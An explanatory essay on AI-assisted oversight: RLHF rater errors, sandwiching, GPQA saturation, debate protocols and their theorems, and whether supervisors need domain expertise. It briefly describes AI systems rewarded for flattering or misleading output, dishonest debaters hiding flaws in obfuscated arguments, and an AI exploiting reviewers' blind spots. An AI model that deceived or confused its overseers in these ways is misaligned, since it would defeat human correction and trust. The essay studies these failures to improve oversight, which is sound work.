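# AI-assisted oversight and the need for human domain expertise

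## What supervising an AI asks of a person

Scalable oversight is research on methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably check unaided. Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest the separate problem of overseeing a very large number of outputs (Jain, Bridgers et al., *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). AI systems now write code, legal analyses and mathematical proofs for people who could not have written them, and someone has to decide whether the work is correct.

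Researchers disagree about how much a person supervising an AI must know. Some hope that AI systems can argue against each other, criticise drafts and run checks well enough for a non-expert to reach a sound verdict. Others hold that the supervisor still needs domain expertise, meaning trained knowledge of the field, to judge the work, set the standard for it and notice recurring errors.

### How a rating becomes behaviour

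A wrong verdict matters because developers use people's verdicts to train AI models. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and it gives each answer a score. Training then adjusts the AI so that its answers get higher scores. Nobody reads most of the answers in this last stage, because the reward model scores them in the rater's place. Some newer methods drop the reward model and train the AI directly on the raters' choices, so they depend just as much on the raters.

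An AI trained on human ratings also learns from the raters' mistakes. The usual reward model assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If 70% of raters, to use an invented figure, preferred an answer containing a hidden mistake to a correct one, the fitted score for the flawed answer would be about 0.85 higher, and training would move the AI towards giving such answers. Hiring ten times as many raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. Careless slips tend to average out over many ratings, but a mistake that most raters share is a systematic error, and the reward model cannot distinguish it from a preference.

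Jain and colleagues describe the resulting risk that an AI is rewarded for output that looks good on the surface, including misleading claims and flattery. Sometimes the damage is easy to see. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) recounts how Stiennon and colleagues trained a model in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts using human ratings. When they pushed the model too hard towards high reward scores, the summaries became repetitive or offensive, and the researchers had to add a penalty for straying too far from summaries that people had written. Anyone can notice that a summary repeats itself, but a person without legal knowledge could miss a wrong reading of a contract.

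In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner wants to leave a three-year flour contract early and asks an AI whether she can. Clause 9 lets either side terminate on 90 days' notice. Clause 14 commits her to buy a minimum quantity each year until the three years are up, and clause 22, near the end, keeps clause 14 in force after termination. She reads two analyses and gives the higher rating to the first, which has two crisp paragraphs explaining that she can give notice and leave. The second is longer and full of conditions, but it correctly includes the warning that she would still owe money for flour she never bought.

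The baker chose the analysis that was clearer, more confidently worded and more welcome, because those were the differences she could see. She was not careless. The important difference was in how three clauses work together, and her experience gave her no reason to check that. Other bakers would probably have made the same choice, so a majority vote would not have helped. A reward model trained on many such ratings will score short, reassuring contract advice above correct advice, and the next version of the AI will produce more of the short, reassuring kind. The supplier's bill may arrive a year later, long after the rating was used, and no mechanism feeds that outcome back into training.

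### Four abilities

The obvious remedy is to have a lawyer do the rating. A lawyer brings several abilities to the job, and a person can have some of them without the others.

Solving the problem means reading the contract without help and writing the correct analysis. Checking one step is a much narrower task. If someone claims that clause 22 keeps clause 14 in force, the checker opens the contract to see whether it does. The bakery owner could probably do that once somebody showed her the clause. A person may also be able to state what a good answer must include, for instance that advice on leaving a contract has to cover every obligation that outlasts it. Another skill is knowing how answers in the field typically go wrong. A partner who has reviewed hundreds of junior lawyers' memos may turn to the survival clause first, because juniors often make mistakes there.

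In Go, people can easily state what good play must achieve, even when they cannot judge individual moves. Cotra points out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good. But the rules determine who wins, so the program could learn from wins and losses without anyone judging its moves. Cotra calls tasks without any such signal "fuzzy", and her examples include health advice, summarising and story-writing. Contract analysis also seems fuzzy, because a court may eventually decide who was right about clause 22, but no program can supply that decision while the model trains.

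Much of the hope for non-expert supervision rests on the assumption that it is easier to identify or criticise a correct answer than to produce one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) state this assumption in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* as a basis for using weaker judges for stronger models. It is often plausible for a single step in an argument, but it does not help someone who does not know what the whole answer has to cover or where to look for problems.

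Four methods recur in the research, and each shifts the burden among these abilities differently.

In critique, a second model, the critic, reads an AI's output and points out flaws. The person no longer has to find the flaws, but still has to decide whether each flaw the critic reports is real.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers over a set number of rounds, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge should have to catch fewer of them alone.

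Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. The consultant has no opponent, so the difference between the judge's accuracy in debate and in consultancy gives an idea of how much an opponent helps the judge.

In automated checking, a program decides whether the work is correct. For example, a set of tests runs the code, or a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. Someone still has to write down exactly what the code should do or what the theorem should state, and the program won't catch a mistake in that specification.

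### Sandwiching

To test whether non-experts can supervise a model with help, researchers need a task on which someone can still check the non-experts' judgements. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a setup called "sandwiching", in which the model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group gets whatever help the researchers can devise and tries to reproduce the judgements of the more capable group. In her examples, people who cannot program supervise a coding model, people who know very little physics or economics supervise long answers on those subjects, and people who barely know one of the two languages supervise a translator between English and French. She expected the help to combine several methods, such as models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, and ways of splitting one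 problem among many people.

The experts only provide the standard for judging the results. In the discussion under her post, Cotra endorsed a strict rule that they take no part in training and that none of their data is used in it. If their data were used, a good result might only show that the model had picked up the experts' knowledge from it.

Sandwiching is meant to prepare for a time when a model outperforms every human at some fuzzy task, leaving no more capable group to check the results. Cotra's working assumption was that techniques that worked in sandwiching would have a good chance of still working then, though she was very unsure what supervision would look like.

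One commenter replied that people have in effect been running this experiment for centuries, for example when a business owner who knows no law sits down with a lawyer to draw up a contract. The lawyer understands contracts but does not know what the owner wants, and the owner has only a rough idea. The commenter expected an owner who also knew the law to get a much better contract, and saw no good solution in practice, but offered no measurements to support this hunch. The example still complicates the third ability above, stating what a good answer must satisfy, because the client holds part of that knowledge and a legal expert rating the work alone would lack it.

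Non-experts are easy to find, but there is more than one way to do it. Another commenter suggested taking people who could do the task and denying them the time or facts they would need. Khan and colleagues did something close to this by having judges answer questions about a story that only the debating models could read. This method is cheap, and the right answer is known. But those judges lacked the text, whereas the bakery owner had every clause in front of her and lacked the skill to read them together. Help that makes up for missing information may not make up for missing skill. Other researchers have used fields that the participants did not know. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), freelancers without the relevant expertise judged an AI's answers on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The same paper reanalyses an early sandwiching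 test that Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022.

### The share of the gap closed

A sandwiching experiment yields three scores: what non-experts manage alone, what they manage with AI help, and what experts manage. Together they give the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (assisted non-expert − unaided non-expert) / (expert − unaided non-expert)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that non-experts answer 52% of questions correctly alone and 73% with help, while experts answer 87%. The help closes 21 points of the 35-point gap between non-experts and experts, a share of 60%. A share of zero means the help made no difference, a negative share means it lowered accuracy, and a share above 100% means the assisted non-experts beat the experts.

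The figure is unstable when experts barely outscore non-experts. If the two groups score 84% and 80%, three more right answers in a hundred close 75% of the gap, and three answers could easily be luck. A more serious problem is that the formula does not account for how people reached their answers. Suppose the AI in the 60% example is right 73% of the time and the non-experts simply copy it. They would also score 73% and close 60% of the gap, without catching any of its mistakes.

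### GPQA and what became of it

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and non-experts came from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Domain experts wrote the questions, which cover biology, physics and chemistry. Each question offers four answers, so guessing scores 25%. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field and highly skilled people from outside it both attempted the questions. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and typically spent more than half an hour on each question.

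According to the benchmark leaderboard Steel.dev, the experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified afterwards. The non-experts, who were capable people with half an hour and a search engine, scored 34%, nine points above chance. The gap was therefore 31 points, or 40 on the adjusted figure, and the choice between them affects the formula's result. An assisted non-expert who scored 50% would have closed 52% of the smaller gap but only 40% of the larger one.

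These scores measure how well people solve hard questions, since Rein's non-experts had to pick the right answer with no worked solution to check and nobody pointing out a doubtful step. They might have done much better at checking someone else's argument, which is what optimists about AI-assisted oversight are counting on. GPQA did establish that access to information does not substitute for training in a field, at least on questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer by looking things up.

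GPQA is no longer useful for sandwiching experiments. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's current flagship model, reports a score of 96.0% for that model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for the five others in the same table. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 96.3% for Astra from an independent run. Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

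The human scores are not exactly comparable with these. Artificial Analysis prints 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside the Diamond scores, but those figures describe the larger set. Diamond keeps only questions that the experts answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did, so the original human answers partly determined which questions were included. Steel.dev lists the expert score as about 69%. By any of these figures, the models now score well above the experts, so they no longer fall between non-experts and experts, as sandwiching requires.

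The formula stops working at the same point. A non-expert who copied Astra's answers would score about 96% without knowing any chemistry. Measured against the original human scores, that is a gain of 62 points on a 31-point gap, or 200%. Supervision could help only on the 4% of questions, about eight of 198, where the model's answer differs from the key. The key may be wrong on some of those, and it would take a chemist, a physicist or a biologist to say which.

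## The case that AI help lets non-experts supervise

When models outscore chemists on chemistry questions, hiring more chemists to rate the answers no longer seems sufficient. Researchers who work on debate think the supervisor may not need to be as capable as the model. A person who could not have produced an answer, or even checked it alone, may still judge it correctly if a second, equally capable AI tries to show what is wrong with it.

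Irving, Christiano and Amodei first made this argument at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Geoffrey Irving later developed it with colleagues at Google DeepMind and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. One paper from that work, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), presents debate alongside recursive reward modelling, a 2018 proposal by Jan Leike and colleagues in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AIs. Both proposals rest on the hope that better AI can also extend human judgement.

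### Why a rival should help

The argument starts from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by what a person can do. On easy tasks, people can show the AI what they want. On harder ones, they can't do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. On even harder tasks, people can't recognise a good answer but might recognise a flaw in it once somebody points it out. If the flaw is too hard to judge, they might be able to judge a reply to it, and the debate continues until the two sides reach something the person understands. In Go, a novice who can't judge a program's move can let a second copy of the program play against it and count the score at the end.

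Debate also depends on the second AI having a reason to expose flaws, which it has because one AI wins only when the other loses. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep its story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, because a single contradiction is enough to refute it. Neither AI has to lie, since both may choose the same answer.

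"AI Safety via Debate" tested its central claim in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two AIs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had named in advance. The honest side won 88.9% of the time. Neither side could lie about a pixel, so the experiment only covers disputes in which the evidence itself is beyond doubt.

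A long dispute must also come down to a step that a layperson can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes the step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without reading the rest of the code.

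Finally, the help should improve as AI does. The two debaters can be copies of one model, so a model that gets better at building a misleading case should also get better at attacking one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used games between AI models to estimate how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model, would succeed across a capability gap of 400 Elo points. In chess, a gap that size means the stronger player can expect ten points out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games, with lower rates for stronger systems. Oversight therefore does not keep pace with AI automatically. The debate result may also not carry over to human judges, because the judge was itself a model and judged better the more capable it was.

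### Ten rounds over a ledger

Suppose two AIs add up a company's expenses for the year from a ledger of 1,024 entries. A gets £412,650 and B gets £411,550. The judge has never kept accounts and does not want to add a thousand numbers.

In the first round, each AI gives one subtotal for entries 1 to 512 and another for entries 513 to 1,024. The judge uses a calculator to confirm that each AI's subtotals add up to its total. Because the totals differ, the AIs must disagree about at least one half, and they name one where they disagree. In the second round, they split that half into two blocks of 256 and do the same. The tenth round leaves a single entry, number 617, a payment for insurance. A lists it as £1,200 and B lists it as £100. The judge opens the invoice, reads £1,200 and rules for A.

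B could have invented different subtotals, but a false total must include a false subtotal, which must include another, and so on down to a single false entry. A has the right figures, so at each step A only has to name a half where B's figure is wrong. To find the false entry, the judge does twenty additions and reads one invoice.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle disputes over how many prime numbers lie below some limit. About 10^30 numbers lie below 2^100, far too many to test one by one, but a hundred rounds of halving reduce the dispute to a single number, which the judge can test. The judge could not come close to producing the count alone, but has hardly more work to do than with a much smaller limit.

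Suppose instead that both AIs agree the invoice reads £1,200, but it pays for a year's insurance from 1 December, and the company's accounting year ends on 31 December. A has counted the whole bill. B has counted one month's share, £100, and treats the other £1,100 as a payment in advance for next year. The halving leads the judge to entry 617 as before, but the invoice no longer shows which AI is right.

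B then cites the accounting rule that a cost belongs to the period it relates to. A replies that companies may ignore the rule when the amount is too small to matter, and that £1,100 out of more than £400,000 is too small. If the company has a written policy of splitting every advance payment above £500, B can show it to the judge. Without such a policy, the judge has to decide whether £1,100 matters in these accounts. Accountants learn to make that kind of decision, but the judge has only two opposing AIs to explain how an accountant would make it. The ten rounds saved the judge from looking through 1,023 other entries but did not make the accounting question any easier.

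Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. The AIs narrow their dispute to one inference: forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and therefore the free functor is unique. If both AIs accept the premises, a judge who knows some basic mathematics but not what a functor is can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether one AI might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

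The functor example works because the inference is valid whatever the words mean. Judging whether something is "too small to matter" does depend on what the words mean, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that people often reason with concepts that nobody can formalise. They also worried that a judge who already believes something false might not be open to persuasion. The closest existing practice they could cite was the courtroom, where experts explain technical details to juries with no training in the field. They left it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough, and several teams have since run such experiments.

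### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists have proved results about how far a limited judge can get with the help of two debaters. In Irving and colleagues' theorem the judge is an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI gives it a proposed solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP, in which every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to verify. When two AIs take turns making statements about a question q, the first can win exactly when

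∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The first AI has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever reply x₁ the second AI gives, the first AI has an answer x₂, and so on until H decides in favor of the first AI.

According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer in a number of turns polynomial in the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it has to run. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one example. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, so adding an opponent appears to let the judge decide far more problems than it could by checking a single AI's solution.

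The theorem lets one choose a suitable judge for each problem, but a company that wants its accounts checked has to use the people it can find. Irving and colleagues drew the more modest lesson that, above some level of judging ability, only the AIs' own capacity limits debate in practice. They did not claim to know whether people are above that level, and they called the comparison with complexity theory an analogy.

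*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines debate query complexity to measure how much of a debate the judge must read, which a theorem about running time does not establish. It is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge has to inspect to decide every case correctly when the honest side plays well. The debate may be enormously long, because only the bits the judge inspects count.

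Their method is a form of cross-examination. A writes out every step of a computation, and B either accepts it or gives the location of one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the location, then the result of that step and the two values that went into it. If the computation is a circuit of s simple logical operations, the location takes about log₂ s bits to write down, and the judge needs at most

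log₂ s + 3

bits in all. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to the judge's reading.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems a judge can decide by inspecting O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some fixed advice added for each input length, and it contains every problem that efficient debate can decide. For problems that depend on the whole input, letting the judge pick bits at random hardly lowers the number of bits the judge must inspect.

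The authors say a judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20, which is about log₂ of a million, is the minimum under their lower bound when the answer depends on every bit. Their upper bound grows with the size of the computation and is about 43 queries for a circuit with a trillion operations. Either number would be very little reading for a person.

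The bits may still be hard to judge. In the February paper, the judge is a machine that compares one logical step with a table and never makes a mistake. In the 2018 theorem, the judge is the algorithm H, whose output settles who wins. Both proofs therefore assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. The theorems apply to the number of questions the judge must answer, which the rounds in the ledger show may be small. Whether £1,100 matters to the accounts counts as one question, just as the figure on an invoice does, although it may be harder to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the use of human value judgements in such a protocol among their open problems.

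### False arguments that neither side can fault

Both theorems also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest AI always finds the flaw in a false argument. Real models have limited computing power, and in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one, even if both know it is there.

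A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two primes of about 300 digits each is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Suppose A claims that such a number is prime, divides the range of possible factors in half, and says that neither half contains one. B knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. B guesses a half, A splits it again, and B guesses again. After about a thousand rounds, they almost certainly reach a number that is not a factor. The judge does the division correctly and rules for A, even though A was lying.

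In this case B could get around the problem by showing the judge the quick test, but an honest AI won't always have a second proof that the judge can follow. In the ledger B could always recalculate a subtotal, so finding the wrong half was no harder than adding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose unplanned in Barnes's experiments, and suspect that training could lead debaters to use them in some settings.

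Doubly-efficient debate (2024), an earlier proposal from some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The honest debater can then win without superior computing power, but the debate no longer narrows to the one piece in dispute, which was much of debate's appeal.

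Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, still narrows the debate but gives the two AIs different jobs. A, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. B, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and does not have to find the false one. A must then pick a claim and say whether B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If A has hidden a flaw so well that A cannot find it either, A cannot reliably show that any of B's probabilities is wrong, and B wins.

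Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with code review. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often guess which parts of the program are likely to contain one and ask for tests there. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to make the code look sound, even if no single test is convincing.

The paper proves two guarantees. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can split its claim into parts it can solve and the split is stable, meaning that small changes in the parts' probabilities do not have a large effect on whether the whole claim is true. Second, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's, even when the split is unstable. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability.

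The protocol rejects some true claims. Suppose A divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number into 1,024 blocks and claims that none contains a factor. B can give each claim a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. A cannot show that any of these figures is far off, yet together they leave room for one factor, which is enough to defeat A's conclusion that the number is prime. The protocol rejects this argument even if the number really is prime, so an honest A would have to find an argument that such small doubts could not defeat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. That may be reasonable when the subject is whether a program works, but it would be a serious drawback in a field where correct reasoning often depends on a long series of steps that must all hold.

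In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, an AI, A, defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. If A says that 66 papers support it when there is no majority, A is wrong about at least 17 of them, because at most 49 do. B then has about one chance in four of finding a wrong one by checking a paper at random. But if A claims only 50, a single mistake overturns the majority, and B would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new protocol lets B object that such an argument is too sensitive to one error, and A then loses.

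Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 when A claims 66 papers and 50 when A claims 50. If every step of a debate has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the debate is d steps deep, one run exposes a false claim with probability at least

1 / ρ^d,

and repeated runs raise the chance. B does not need to know which of A's smaller claims is false, only how the conclusion depends on them. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this holds for every single question, whereas the 2025 protocol was sound only on average.

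In the ledger example, B's own ability to add contributed much of the result. Each round produces two subtotals that must both be right, so ρ is 2, and the guarantee for ten rounds is one in 1,024. If B could not add, B would do no better than someone opening entries at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can improve on the order of ρ^d questions as long as human judgement is a "black box", which the protocol can consult but whose workings it cannot use.

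### When the judge makes mistakes

Li and colleagues defend their rule by pointing out that human judgements are imprecise and that an argument which collapses after one small error deserves suspicion. The rule protects the verdict from arguments that hide one false claim among many. In their proofs, however, the human answer at the end of a debate is correct by definition, so if the person misjudges the final claim, this does not count as an error.

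Such errors could make repeated debates reject nearly all honest debaters. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 64 runs catch it at least 63% of the time. But if the judge wrongly rejects a true statement 5% of the time, independently in each run, and a single rejection is enough for A to lose, an honest A would get through all 64 runs less than 4% of the time.

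Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a paper from September, allow for the person's mistakes explicitly. Their setting has one AI making a claim and one person checking it, with no opponent. The person runs a series of checks, rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If a correctly performed check would let a false claim through with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c, then the false claim passes with probability at most

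1 − c(1 − q).

The main example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI's timetable has any clashes. The organiser lists 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and in each round picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the timetable violates one of the 100, q = 0.99. If the organiser makes the comparison correctly 90% of the time, a faulty timetable can pass each check with probability up to 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks. Debate is supposed to help because an AI opponent that had found the clash could point straight to it.

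A correct timetable also has to pass all 332 rounds. With a 10% error rate per check, its guaranteed chance of doing so is practically zero. To guarantee acceptance nine times out of ten, the organiser could get no more than about one comparison in 2,800 wrong, even if the AI always supplied the right records.

Short checks work better when each has a good chance of catching an error. To verify the product of two tables of numbers, a person can redo the full multiplication or run a quick randomised test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five quick tests keep the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for doing the full multiplication by hand with the same total effort. The full multiplication would be conclusive if done perfectly, but the person is more likely to make a mistake. The example supports breaking work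 into small steps, although it depends on figures for mental workload that Zhang and colleagues assumed.

The hardest number to obtain is c. It has to hold after every possible exchange with the AI, including those where the AI makes a mistake more likely by arranging accurate records confusingly. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people or tasks cannot establish this. If reviewers get 95% of comparisons right overall but usually fail on one kind of clash, an AI could produce clashes of that kind. In their model, c rises with the reviewer's expertise and effort and falls with the amount of material the reviewer has to keep in mind. They tested no people, and the values in their examples are illustrative.

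## The case that supervisors still need deep domain knowledge

People who think supervisors need domain expertise doubt that a layperson's chance of carrying out a check correctly, c, is high enough for specialist work. They also doubt that a layperson would know which checks to make.

Suppose the manager of a small hospital, who has no medical training, asks an AI to write a dosing protocol for the antibiotic gentamicin. Too low a dose leaves the infection alive, and too high a dose can damage the kidneys and permanently harm the patient's hearing. An AI critic lists its objections to the protocol, and the manager decides which to accept before the nurses start using it.

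Four arguments suggest that she needs to know pharmacology, or to work with someone who does. She would need this knowledge to tell a good objection from a bad one (recognition), to know what the protocol has to achieve (standards), to notice errors that recur (patterns), and to find out whether this way of reviewing protocols works at all (audit). The arguments rest on different assumptions, so evidence could refute one without refuting the others.

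### What automation leaves to people

The worry is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to operators of industrial plants and aircraft when computers take over routine work.

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and give operators the tasks that are left. Operators then have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching the process, the experienced operator may control it no better than a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build this knowledge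 by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, which later generations would not have.

Monitoring an automated plant is harder than it looks. Even motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also have to know how the process should behave, and monitoring gives them little opportunity to learn that. In Anthropic's research on how AI is changing its own staff's work, some employees similarly feared losing technical depth or becoming less able to supervise the output of the company's model Claude.

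A pharmacist who used to work out doses and now only approves the AI's protocols would be in the operator's position, but the hospital manager never had the skill to lose. Part of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to the manager, because it concerns people who must act within seconds or minutes. Bainbridge thought people could solve problems impressively when they had time. The manager can spend all afternoon on the protocol, but she won't learn in that time how a frail patient's body handles gentamicin.

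Bainbridge also described a problem that expertise does not solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it when they disagree. She called this "an impossible task", and pharmacists would face it too once an AI was better than they were at dosing. As a partial remedy, she proposed that the computer decide by methods and at a speed the operator could follow, even if other methods were more efficient. Debate is a similar remedy because it proceeds in small steps that a person can follow.

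### Recognition

The protocol bases the dose on the patient's actual weight. The critic objects that gentamicin spreads poorly into fat, so very heavy patients will get too much. At 5 mg per kilogram, a man who is 170 cm tall and weighs 130 kg would get 650 mg. The usual adjustment counts only 40% of the weight above his ideal weight, which reduces the dose to about 460 mg. The AI that wrote the protocol replies that patients with severe infections need a high first dose and that too low a dose could kill them.

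The manager can check both multiplications, but both AIs also make a valid point about pharmacology, and she can't tell which point matters more for this patient.

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty among people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the layperson can assess either the issue or the experts, but the first option is "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Goldman and his successors therefore looked for indirect evidence, such as each expert's track record. Two AIs provide little such evidence, especially if they are copies of one model with the same record and the same confident style.

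The recognition argument therefore assumes that a judge without the relevant training cannot check a specialist objection, and that a judge who cannot check it can only treat it as testimony, as some judges in experiments have done. Suppose 80% of the critic's objections are correct. If the manager finds true and false objections equally convincing, an objection that convinces her is still only 80% likely to be correct. Her best policy is to accept them all, including the 20% that are wrong, so her review adds nothing. Critics do sometimes report flaws that are not there, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments.

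In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argues that people who hope AI will work out how to make AI safe still need domain knowledge to supervise it. Distinguishing an expert from a confident fool takes some expertise, so a rater without it cannot reliably reward expert work. Wentworth also expects partial knowledge to help, so a manager who had taken a short pharmacology course should do better than one who had not. In *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, Jarrahi (2026) argues that AI has made analysis easier to produce but no easier to verify. Neither essay includes original measurements.

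The best reply is the assumption behind debate, that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. One reviewer of Wentworth's post pointed out that if this were mostly false, open discussion would hardly work, and someone who had solved AI safety could not convince anyone else. The critic might also reduce its objection to something the manager can check as well as anyone, such as the page of a dosing manual that tells staff to use an adjusted weight when calculating doses for obese patients. This reply is much weaker if the manual allows exceptions for severe infections and leaves the decision to the clinician.

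Researchers could settle whether the recognition argument holds in a given field by showing laypeople true and false objections, equally well written, to work they cannot judge alone. If the laypeople accepted the true objections and rejected the false ones about as reliably as experts such as pharmacists, the argument would be wrong about that field. If they accepted both kinds at the same rate, they would only be repeating the critic's judgment.

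### Standards

Suppose the two AIs agree on the right dose. The protocol still doesn't specify when nurses should measure the level of gentamicin in the patient's blood, or who should change the dose if the patient's kidney function worsens on the third day. The manager got a correct answer to her question about the dose, but she didn't know that a gentamicin protocol without blood tests is unsafe even if its doses are right.

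A debate can only compare answers to the question it is given, just as a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a wrongly translated theorem. Wentworth illustrates the problem with a comedy video in which a client orders seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people delegate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. Trial and error won't help a client who doesn't notice the failures. A better interface could prevent some misunderstandings, but its designer would have to know which ones to expect.

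Jarrahi makes the standards argument too. Someone has to frame the problem, identify the constraints and decide what a workable result would look like. He doubts that an AI can do this without knowing the organisation it works for.

However, experts might only have to supply the standard once, and an AI could then apply it to any number of cases. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at Forum AI, which builds these evaluations and so has an interest in the result. Senior experts explain in interviews how they judge particular AI outputs, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of outputs, and developers adjust an AI judge to match those labels as closely as possible.

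In a test on the neutrality of AI answers about the news, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against their consensus on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The calibrated judges also did substantially better at assessing the quality of the sources that AI answers cited than frontier models that had not been calibrated in the same way.

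Pharmacists could write a similar standard for dosing protocols that includes blood tests and adjusted weights, and the manager could then rely on it without learning pharmacology. This would save a great deal of expert time, but experts would still have to write the standard and revise it later. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep only 65% of their test questions fixed and replace the rest as the field changes.

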